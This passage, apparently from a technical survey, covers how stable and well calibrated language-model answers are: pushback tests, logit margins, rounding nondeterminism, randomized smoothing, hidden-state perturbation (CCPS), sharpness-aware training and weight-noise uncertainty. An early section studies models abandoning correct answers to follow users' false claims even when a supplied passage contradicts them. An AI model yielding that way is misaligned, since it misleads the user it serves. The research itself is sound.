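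Suppose users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A model that is 95% sure of its answer has odds of 19 to 1, which an objection cuts to about 3 to 1, or 76%. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. A model that is 60% sure should fall to 20% and look for another answer. If the same user repeats the objection without adding anything, the model's confidence should change little further, because the second message is not independent of the first.

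In an experiment where the tester objects to every answer, the objections carry no information and the model should ideally ignore them, but it has no way of knowing this. The false consensus in *Illusions of Confidence?* has the same problem. Agreement among six peers would be strong evidence if they were independent and each usually right, but much weaker if they were copies of one model, since copies tend to repeat the same errors. A model that reads only that several AI systems agree cannot tell whether they are independent.

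The source tests are also hard to interpret. Accuracy fell further when the false text came from a medium- or high-credibility source than when it came from a conspiracy forum. Part of that difference is sensible, because a reader should trust *Nature* more than an anonymous post. True facts about Leibniz, however, are irrelevant to a question whose answer is Newton, so a model should never change its answer after reading them. The losses in the table above do not separate these cases, and some may come from models reasonably trusting a source that the researchers had falsified.

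A test has to vary both the truth of the user's claim and the evidence that comes with it to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of evidence. Dutta and colleagues did this with 115 conversations in which one of three models had already adopted a false answer. The user then made a true or false claim, with or without a human-checked passage that supported the true answer. An automatic grader counted how often the replies contained the right answer.

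| User's claim | Without evidence | With evidence for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 110 of 115 | 114 of 115 |
| False | 7 of 115 | 33 of 115 |

The bottom row shows that the models mostly followed the user's claim, whatever the passage said, so the top row alone would overstate how well they accept corrections. The evidence raised the number of right answers from 7 to 33, though a stricter grader accepted only 24 of those 33, and the user's claim had far more effect. The result was about the same when the model had not yet made an error, with 22 of 115 answers staying right after a false claim accompanied by true evidence.

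The combination is unusual because a user who quotes a passage normally agrees with it, so it may be unclear whether a model should follow the user or the passage. Still, the right answer could be found in the passage, and the models usually did not use it. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

A useful test therefore reports both how often the model keeps a right answer when a challenge is false and how often it corrects a wrong answer when a challenge is true. A model that never changes its answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a model that always agrees with the user does the reverse. Dutta and colleagues mention two benchmarks that test both directions, DuET-PD and SycoBench-600. A model could still score well on both rates by accepting anything that looks like a citation if every true challenge comes with evidence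 and every false one comes without it.

Measures that keep answers stable under pressure can also block genuine corrections. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that re-asks the question whenever an answer changes, using two fresh conversations with different wordings. If the fresh answers agree, the policy returns that answer, and otherwise it gives none. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to 0. On a separate set of cases where the user's correction was genuine, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to 0, because the fresh conversations left out the correction along with the pressure. An overseer who rechecks a changed answer this way should also read any evidence the user supplied.

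## Logit margins and nudges to the model's internal state

Resampling, rewording and pushback all test an answer by checking whether it changes. Someone with access to the model's logits can also measure how close an answer is to changing. The basic measure is the logit margin, the chosen answer's lead over its nearest rival. If there are only two possible answers, the softmax turns a margin m into a probability:

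probability of the leading answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

With two possible answers, a logit margin of 0 gives the top answer a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 6 gives 99.75%. With more than two, the margin m determines only the ratio between the top two probabilities, which is e^m. For example, an answer whose logit is 2 higher than each of ten others has a probability of only 42%.

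### From margin to distance

How stable an answer is depends on its margin and on how fast that margin can shrink. The robust margin at distance ε is the smallest margin that any nudge of length ε or less can produce. Suppose the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance. A nudge of length ε can then lower it by at most εL, so

robust margin ≥ m − εL

The answer cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, which means at any distance below m/L.

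Suppose answers A and B are to different questions, each with two options. A has a margin of 6 and an L of 20, while B has a margin of 2 and an L of 2. The model gives A a probability of 99.75% and B a probability of 88%.

| Length of the nudge | Lowest margin for A | Lowest margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | −14 | 0 |

A nudge of length 0.3 can bring answer A to a tie, but answer B needs a nudge of length 1, so B is more stable even though the model is less confident in it. A test that used only nudges shorter than 0.3 would miss this difference, because neither answer could change.

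These figures are worst cases. If the margin of A usually falls more slowly than 20 per unit, the answer may stay the same well beyond 0.3. A tester can estimate the rate from the gradient at the original input, but the gradient gives the rate only near that input, and the margin may fall faster further away.

Distance is also harder to define for text than for images. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a researcher can shift those numbers slightly. But almost none of the shifted embeddings correspond to a real word, and a rewording replaces whole tokens. The bound therefore applies more directly to nudges inside the model than to paraphrases.

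### The margin of the right answer

An overseer can calculate only the margin of the answer the model chose, which is never negative. Morosini and colleagues instead use the true margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers. They relate it mathematically to calibration and sharpness. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a logit of 9, Canberra 6 and Melbourne 2, the margin of its chosen answer is 3 but the true margin is −3.

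An overseer who could calculate the true margin would know whether to trust the answer, because the margin is negative whenever the answer is wrong. The calculation requires the correct answer, which researchers have for training data but an overseer normally does not. A large robust margin for the chosen answer predicts that the answer will stay the same, whether it is right or wrong.

### Near-ties and rounding

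Some of the smallest nudges come from rounding when the computer adds numbers, which can make the sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that output varies at a temperature of zero because the order of additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would repeat its output exactly, but users cannot control how many other requests arrive with theirs. Many engineers instead attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The paper argues against this explanation because repeating the same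 matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time.

The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference changed the wording but not the truth of the answer. When the lab used code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

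Rounding can also change final answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. They used greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and 0 in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems.

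On MATH-500, more than 90% of the same model's outputs diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but its BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. Many of the diverging outputs probably reached the same final answer, although changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right may also have cancelled out.

In one near-tie from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit margin of about 0.12. In another set-up, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have".

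Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how far rounding moves the margin. They ran a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model twice on the same 32,640 token positions, first with each text alone and then with each text in a batch of 32.

| Number format | Typical change in the margin | Limit for 99.9% of changes | Positions where the top token flipped |
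|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

BF16 stores three fewer binary digits of precision than FP16, another 16-bit format, so its rounding steps are 8 times as large (2³). The typical change was also 8 times as large. In another FP16 run, all 62 flips of the top token happened at margins below 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had margins that small, and the top token flipped at 4.4% of those.

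The effect of batching on the margins can depend on the length of the text. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, batching changed no margins with sequences of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens, a batch of eight changed the margin at more than half of the positions. A tester who used only 512-token sequences could therefore wrongly conclude that the system is perfectly reproducible.

### Rechecking only the close calls

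If rounding moves no logit by more than ε, the leading token's logit can fall by at most ε and its rival's can rise by at most ε, so rounding can eliminate only a margin of 2ε or less. This is the bound m − εL with L = 2, with distance measured as the largest change in any logit.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses this rule to decide which tokens to check. In five models, changing the batch size flipped between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the two texts diverged. If flips are independent, a rate of 0.5% per token gives a 200-token answer about a 63% chance of at least one flip.

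Their system recalculates a token with slower, reproducible arithmetic only when its margin is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, rechecking 19% of tokens made every tested output reproducible, so a small margin is a good warning sign. But fewer than 1% of this model's tokens flip, so most of the rechecks must have confirmed the original token. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the system had to recheck half of the tokens. In about 10% of that model's flips, the replacement was not among its 50 most likely tokens, so the gap between the top two candidates is a less complete guide for that model.

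Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce close calls by training the model to widen its own margins. Compared with ordinary training on the same mathematics problems, flips fell from 197 to 128, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. An earlier version of their method instead widened the true margin by raising the token that actually came next in the training text. This made near-ties more common because that token often started in third place or lower and rose until it almost tied with the leader.

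Removing the rounding differences altogether takes more time or memory. In the Thinking Machines test, a server normally took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, but 42 seconds with an improved version of the reproducible code. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the result can still depend on the type of GPU. Reproducible output helps auditors who need to repeat a run, but it does not make the answer more robust. The 1,000 identical texts about Feynman would look stable, yet the near-tie at token 103 would remain, and a slight rewording of the prompt could still change which token ranks first.

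### Voting under random noise

The bound m − εL is difficult to use when nobody knows L, as is normally the case for a large network. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed that a method called randomized smoothing can give a guarantee without it. The tester adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common result. If one class is sufficiently more common than the others, the winner of the vote provably stays the same for every input within a certain distance, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. That distance is the certified radius:

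radius = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise. The winner's share of the votes is at least p₁, and the runner-up's share is at most p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when the winner's share is at least 90% and 1.16 when it is at least 99%.

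The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. If 90% of the cloud lies on one side of the boundary between two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the input that far towards the boundary would put half of the cloud on each side and tie the vote. The formula has the same form as m/L, with Φ⁻¹(p₁) as the margin and 1/σ as the margin's fastest possible rate of change. The tester knows this rate because they chose the noise.

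A large radius requires many samples, because the tester has to estimate p₁ from them. If σ is 0.5 and 100 noisy copies all get the same result, p₁ is at least 97% at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.94. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only about 2.0. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certificates need tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models.

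The guarantee covers only the result of the vote, so the model's ordinary answer to the original input could still change within the radius. It applies to wrong answers as well as right ones.

### What carries over to text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that normally distributed noise has no direct meaning for tokens, because they come from a fixed list with nothing in between. Researchers have therefore used other kinds of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote on the sentence's class. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes noise that randomly masks or replaces words. Its certificate holds if the correct class keeps a probability of at least 0.5 under the worst change within the allowed distance.

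Both methods suit tasks with a fixed set of classes. Generated answers are harder to certify because changing one token shifts the probabilities of all later ones, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes. Standard certificates also count any different token as a failure, even if the meaning is the same. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* avoids this by sorting outputs into classes before counting votes.

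Votes can also certify an answer against changes to the training data. The poisoning paper builds on an older method in which developers split the data into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the leader to its rival, which reduces the lead by 2. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives any k changes. For example, a vote of 30 to 19 is safe against any five changed examples.

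Agreement across a few paraphrases doesn't amount to a certificate, because a certificate has to cover every change within its limit, including changes nobody sampled.

### Pushing the final hidden state

Random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, calculated a damaging direction and pushed the model's internal state along it. Their method, CCPS, changes the final hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the last layer passes to the output head, the part of the model that computes the logits. In Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 numbers. The method has four steps:

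1. For each token of the answer, calculate the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would reduce the token's probability fastest.
2. Move the hidden state 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units in that direction, and compute the logits each time.
3. Summarize the results in 75 features. These include the push needed to put another token first, the margin and entropy after the pushes, and how far the probabilities moved.
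4. Give the features to a small neural network that estimates the chance that the whole answer is right.

The language model itself does not change. The small network has fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters for multiple-choice answers and about 22,000 for open-ended ones. In each case, the researchers trained it on more than 18,000 answers they had already marked right or wrong. They then tested it on questions from MMLU, with and without answer options, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

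On average across four models, CCPS had a 55% lower expected calibration error (ECE) and a 21% lower Brier score than the best rival method, and its AUROC was 6 points higher. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of CCPS, then that of the best rival.

| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
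| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.62 |

AUROC improves by an average of 9 points on the multiple-choice questions but less than 1 point on the open-ended ones, where another method did better for two of the four models. The calibration results are more consistent. The ECE of CCPS stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 in all 12 combinations, and no other method had a lower one.

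Three of the rivals, all probes that read the model's activations, did surprisingly badly. Their AUROCs were 0.49 to 0.51 throughout, which is no better than chance. The probe that Tan and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.79 even on self-consistent errors. The two studies used different questions, and the CCPS study tested its probes on question sets they had not been trained on. Even so, scores this low suggest that better-tuned rivals might have narrowed the gap.

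### Whether the push adds anything to the margin

The output head is a simple linear layer. It has a fixed list of weights for each token, and it computes the token's logit by multiplying those weights with the hidden state and adding up the results. Suppose only two tokens, a and b, have a realistic chance, and their weights are w_a and w_b. The direction that hurts a most then runs straight from w_a towards w_b, and each unit of movement lowers the margin by the distance between them:

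push needed to flip = m / |w_a − w_b|

This is m/L again, but here L depends only on the two tokens. Suppose the letters A and B are the only serious options on two questions, and |w_a − w_b| is 1.5. An answer with a margin of 3 then flips after a push of 2, and one with a margin of 6 flips after a push of 4. The answer with the larger margin always needs the larger push, so the earlier example, in which the less confident answer was more stable, could not occur here.

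When more than two tokens are plausible, the direction also depends on the probabilities and weights of the other competing tokens, so the features contain more information than the margin alone. But the features all come from the original hidden state and the fixed weights of the output head. The push never passes through the earlier layers, where a rewording or a misleading passage would start to change the calculation. CCPS therefore doesn't measure how fast the margin would fall if the question changed.

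The 75 features also include the original margin and entropy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured which features mattered using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. The original entropy was consistently important, and so were several features measured after the push, such as the remaining margin. The estimated chance that the answer was right also rose with the size of the push needed to flip the token. However, because the features overlap so much, SHAP cannot show how well the classifier would do without some of them.

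A better test would train the same classifier on the original features alone and compare the two versions. The paper reports neither this comparison nor a baseline that uses only the raw margin, so the improvement may come largely from training on thousands of marked answers, with the pushes adding little. The results support using CCPS to estimate whether an answer is right when an overseer has marked examples and access to the model's internals. They are much weaker evidence that the estimate works because of internal stability.

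Khanmohammadi and colleagues also did not test whether answers that need a larger push change less often when someone rewords the question. They suggest perturbing other layers in future work. A push nearer the input would pass through more of the network, so it could reveal differences in sensitivity that a push at the final layer cannot.

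## Sharpness of the loss landscape

The nudges in the previous section changed a model's input or activations but not its weights. Further training or rounding can change the weights too. The loss landscape is the model's training error, or loss, as a function of its weights. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

### One weight, then billions

Imagine two models with a single weight w. Both reach a loss of zero at w = 3:

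flat model: L(w) = (w − 3)²

sharp model: L(w) = 100 × (w − 3)²

If w moves to 3.1, the loss rises to 0.01 for the flat model and to 1 for the sharp one. The curvature (the second derivative of the loss) is 2 for the flat model and 200 for the sharp one.

A real model has many weights, written together as θ, and a nudge ε can change all of them at once. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, give the usual definition, which takes the worst nudge of length ρ or less:

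sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) − L(θ)

With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness of the two models is 0.01 and 1. Other researchers, including those behind *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), define sharpness as the curvature in the steepest direction. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights. At a minimum, the two definitions are closely related for small ρ:

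sharpness ≈ ½ × largest curvature × ρ²

The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers look for ways to measure sharpness without computing it. *TuneAhead* (2026) adds random noise to the weights several times and averages the rise in loss. This takes little compute, but it can miss a steep direction. If only one direction in a million is steep, a random nudge raises the loss, on average, by a millionth of what a nudge of the same length in the steep direction would. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a measure that needs fewer than ten forward passes and applies it to models with 7 billion parameters.

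Even if sharpness were easy to measure exactly, an overseer could not use it to rank a model's answers, because the loss is an average over many examples and all the answers share one sharpness. The overseer could calculate sharpness from the loss on a single question, but that requires the correct answer. With the model's own answer in its place, the calculation measures how stable that answer is, meaning how quickly its probability falls as the weights change, but not whether it is correct.

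### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each update has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this worse point.
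4. Return to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

Suppose a loss landscape has a steep valley with a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 200, and a gentle valley with a minimum loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 2. The steep valley is better under the ordinary training objective because its minimum is lower. But the highest loss within a distance of ρ = 0.1 from the minimum is 1 in the steep valley and 0.06 in the gentle one, so the gentle valley is better under SAM's objective. SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubles the computation.

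*Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines why SAM also reduces overconfidence. SAM's uphill step lowers the probability of the correct label. Under an assumption about the curvature, and with one example per update, the new probability is at most the old one times e^(−ρ‖g‖/2), where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If ρ is 0.2 and the gradient has length 1, a probability of 99% falls to 90% or less. The paper shows that training on this lowered probability acts much like a reward for less extreme predictions. Because the proof relies on an inequality, it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee any particular calibration error.

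They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on test images, before and after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen using separate labelled images.

| Model | Ordinary | SAM | Ordinary, scaled | SAM, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
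| ViT-S/32 | 0.091 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.017 |

SAM also raised accuracy by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. But temperature scaling removed at least three quarters of SAM's calibration advantage, so a developer with labelled data can get most of the calibration benefit without SAM. Temperature scaling never changes which answer ranks first, so it can improve calibration a lot while leaving every top answer as fragile as before.

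Results on corrupted images show that a model can stay fairly well calibrated even when many of its answers change. Under one kind of pixel noise, ViT-S/16 had an ECE of 0.186 with ordinary training and 0.050 with SAM. The SAM-trained model's accuracy still fell from 75% to 29%, so the noise must have changed at least 46% of its answers. Its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, which is useful to an overseer.

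Jang and colleagues found a link between flatness and calibration in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the numbers that represent the text prompt for each new image, raised CLIP's average accuracy from 63.4% to 64.6% but also raised its ECE from 0.047 to 0.117. Starting the tuning from a prompt in a flatter region gave an accuracy of 65.4% and an ECE of 0.041, so most of the improvement in ECE came from reversing the increase caused by tuning. They also cite earlier work in which data augmentation improved calibration but often led to sharper minima.

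Developers have started using the same idea on language models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) adds the uphill step to reinforcement learning for reasoning, aiming to improve reasoning ability rather than calibration.

### How closely calibration follows sharpness

Morosini and colleagues tracked ECE and sharpness throughout training, whereas most studies of this link measure a model once, after training. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared five optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent (GD) uses all the training data for each update, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch. AdamW is the usual choice for language models, and Muon is a newer optimizer that evens out the sizes of the gradient's components. The table gives the correlation between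 ECE and sharpness during training, averaged over four learning rates.

| | GD | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on training images | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| ECE on test images | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.98 |

On the training images, both quantities start small, rise and then fall. Any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly, so the correlations alone are weak evidence of cause. On the test images, the correlation disappears for AdamW and Muon. The correlation for Muon varied so much between learning rates (standard deviation 0.28) that it is compatible with no correlation.

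Morosini and colleagues explain the link through m, the robust margin of the correct class. They define Q as the average of e^(−m) over all examples. With K classes, they prove

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

To see why, let p be the probability of the correct class. If the model is right, its confidence is p, which is 1 − p below the ideal value of 1. If it is wrong, its confidence is at most 1 − p above the ideal value of 0, because the probabilities add up to 1. ECE is at most the average of these gaps. Each of the K − 1 other classes has a probability of at most e^(−m) × p, so each gap is at most (K − 1) × e^(−m).

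Sharpness has a similar upper limit, 2C²(K − 1)Q, where C limits how strongly the weights can move the logits. As training widens the margins, Q shrinks, which lowers both limits. Once the model classifies every training image correctly, ECE also has a proven lower limit, Q/K, with Q now calculated from the ordinary margins. From then on, ECE and Q have to fall together.

The upper limit is much less useful on test data. A wrong answer has a negative margin, so it adds more than 1 to the sum that Q averages. With ten classes and 20% of answers wrong, Q is above 0.2 and the limit is above 1.8, but ECE can never exceed 1. The limit excludes no possible ECE value unless accuracy is above 89%. The test accuracies that Morosini and colleagues report for their main comparison range from 75% to about 86%. They do not claim that their limits are tight.

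They also tested whether flat minima themselves improve calibration. SAM kept sharpness below that of GD and SGD, yet its ECE on the training images peaked at a similar level and fell more slowly. ECE peaked lower and fell faster with Muon and with BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, although neither method led to especially flat regions. Morosini and colleagues conclude that limiting movement in steep directions during training matters more than ending in a flat region. BulkSGD became unstable when it removed too many directions. Muon pushed the training margins so high that training ECE fell almost to zero, but its advantage did not carry over to test images, where the model stayed overconfident.

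### CalMO

Guided by the limit on ECE, the researchers designed a training objective called CalMO, which tries to widen the robust margin directly:

CalMO loss = cross-entropy + 0.5 × robustness term + 0.01 × smoothness term

Cross-entropy is the ordinary loss, −ln p. The robustness term measures how much the predicted probabilities change when a short search alters the image in a damaging way, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The smoothness term is the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to the image, so it penalizes margins that could shrink quickly under small changes to the image.

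Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20, another small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for the same number of steps with each loss. The table gives the results on test images.

| Optimizer | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.056 | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.045 | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.019 | 80.3% | 81.7% |
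| SAM | 0.020 | 0.017 | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The gain for Muon is large and clear, but the gain for SAM is within the variation between runs (about 0.005). For the other three optimizers, one of the two added terms alone did slightly better than both together, so only the Muon result supports the full combination.

With ordinary cross-entropy, SAM had by far the lowest test ECE of the four optimizers, which agrees with the ImageNet results. It was also the most accurate, which may account for part of the difference. So the finding that flat minima don't explain good calibration applies to training images, and SAM may still improve calibration on new ones.

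CalMO is more relevant to stable answers than SAM is, because it targets the robust margin and both of its added terms concern changes to the image rather than the weights. However, Morosini and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy, not how often answers flipped. They tested only small image classifiers and left language models to future work. The method would need adapting before anyone could use it on text.

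### Perturbing the weights to score one answer

Testers can also use weight perturbation to score a single answer. They make several copies of the model with slightly different weights, ask each one the same question and count how many give a different answer from the original model. The fraction that do is a flip rate under weight perturbation, and testers can calculate it without knowing the correct answer.

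With access to probabilities, the tester can separate disagreement between the copies from uncertainty within each copy. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) does this for each token with a standard formula, where H is entropy:

disagreement = H(average of the copies' probabilities) − average of each copy's H

If two copies each give answers A and B a 50% probability, the disagreement is 0. If one copy gives A 99% and the other gives B 99%, the disagreement is 0.64, although the average probability of each answer is still 50%.

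The tester also has to decide how far to move the weights. Bayesian methods sample from the sets of weights that explain the training data well, treating all of them as plausible. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) combines this with SAM by training a distribution of models to lie in flat regions of the loss landscape. For large language models, researchers usually perturb only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed.

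*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches for the most noise that can be added to a finished adapter before its training loss changes by more than a set amount, such as 0.3%. It then averages the probabilities from ten noisy copies. The amount of noise therefore depends on sharpness. In the one-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of σ raises the average loss by σ² in the flat model and 100σ² in the sharp one, so the flat model can take noise with ten times the standard deviation for the same rise in loss.

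With Llama 3.1 8B and a standard adapter, averaging the copies lowered ECE from 0.164 to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.070 to 0.051 on ARC-Easy. For an adapter trained on elementary science questions and tested on college chemistry, ECE fell from 0.325 to 0.146. These results show that averaging makes probabilities less overconfident, but not whether the answers on which the copies disagree are the wrong ones.

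### Whether disagreement reveals errors

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) tested that directly on six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They added random noise to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers, which approximates changing some of the weights and makes it possible to run many different copies of a model in one batch. Each copy kept the same noise throughout its answer. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, with and without noise, and used the entropy of the final answers to predict whether the majority answer was wrong.

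| Task | Gain in AUROC from noise, across six models | Llama 3.2 3B without noise | Llama 3.2 3B with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Noise had the largest effect on mathematics, perhaps because a model writes out several steps and small changes can build up. On GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved detection, while raising the temperature to 1.0 barely helped. The method needs some marked answers because the researchers used validation data to choose the amount of noise.

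Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, found almost no gain from a version that needs less compute. They rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models to 8 bits and used this copy to answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They then ran a second copy, rounded to fewer bits, on the same questions and scored each answer by how little probability the second copy gave it. For comparison, they reran the 8-bit copy with the answer options in a different order. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on the half of the questions they had set aside for testing.

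| Score | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the option probabilities, no extra run | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Second copy with 6-bit weights | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Same copy, options reordered | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Entropy and similar measures plus the 6-bit copy | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Entropy and similar measures plus reordered options | 0.742 | 0.815 |

For the smaller model, the score from the 6-bit copy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so the extra run mostly duplicated the first. The score from reordered options had a correlation of only 0.47. Among the third of answers with the lowest entropy, 29.5% were wrong, and the reordering score identified these errors with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for entropy. For multiple-choice questions, changing the input therefore seems to expose more errors than changing the weights.

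More damage to the weights made the score worse. A 4-bit copy of the smaller model changed 51% of the answers, and a 3-bit copy changed 74%. One measure of disagreement with the 3-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.41, below chance, because a nearly random copy disagrees most with confident answers. Random noise of about the same size as the 4-bit rounding gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.65, depending on the draw. A score based on one perturbed copy may therefore depend heavily on chance.

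The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues compared noise with ordinary sampling and tuned the size of the noise. Khan and T compared one extra copy with exact probabilities for every option, which ten samples can only estimate. In the first study, noise helped least on short trivia answers, which are closer to multiple choice than worked mathematics is. The evidence suggests that weight noise is most useful when the answer follows a chain of reasoning and exact probabilities are unavailable.

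### Curvature and memorized facts

A model's loss can be flat on average even when small changes to its weights could erase some facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) shows how this can happen. Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorized example rises steeply in some directions, but those directions differ from one example to the next. The loss therefore looks flat in those directions when averaged over many examples, but stays highly curved in directions that many examples share.

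The researchers sorted the weight directions in three layers of OLMo 2 7B by average curvature, removed the flattest ones, and tested the model again. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
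| Reciting memorized passages | 3% to 16% |

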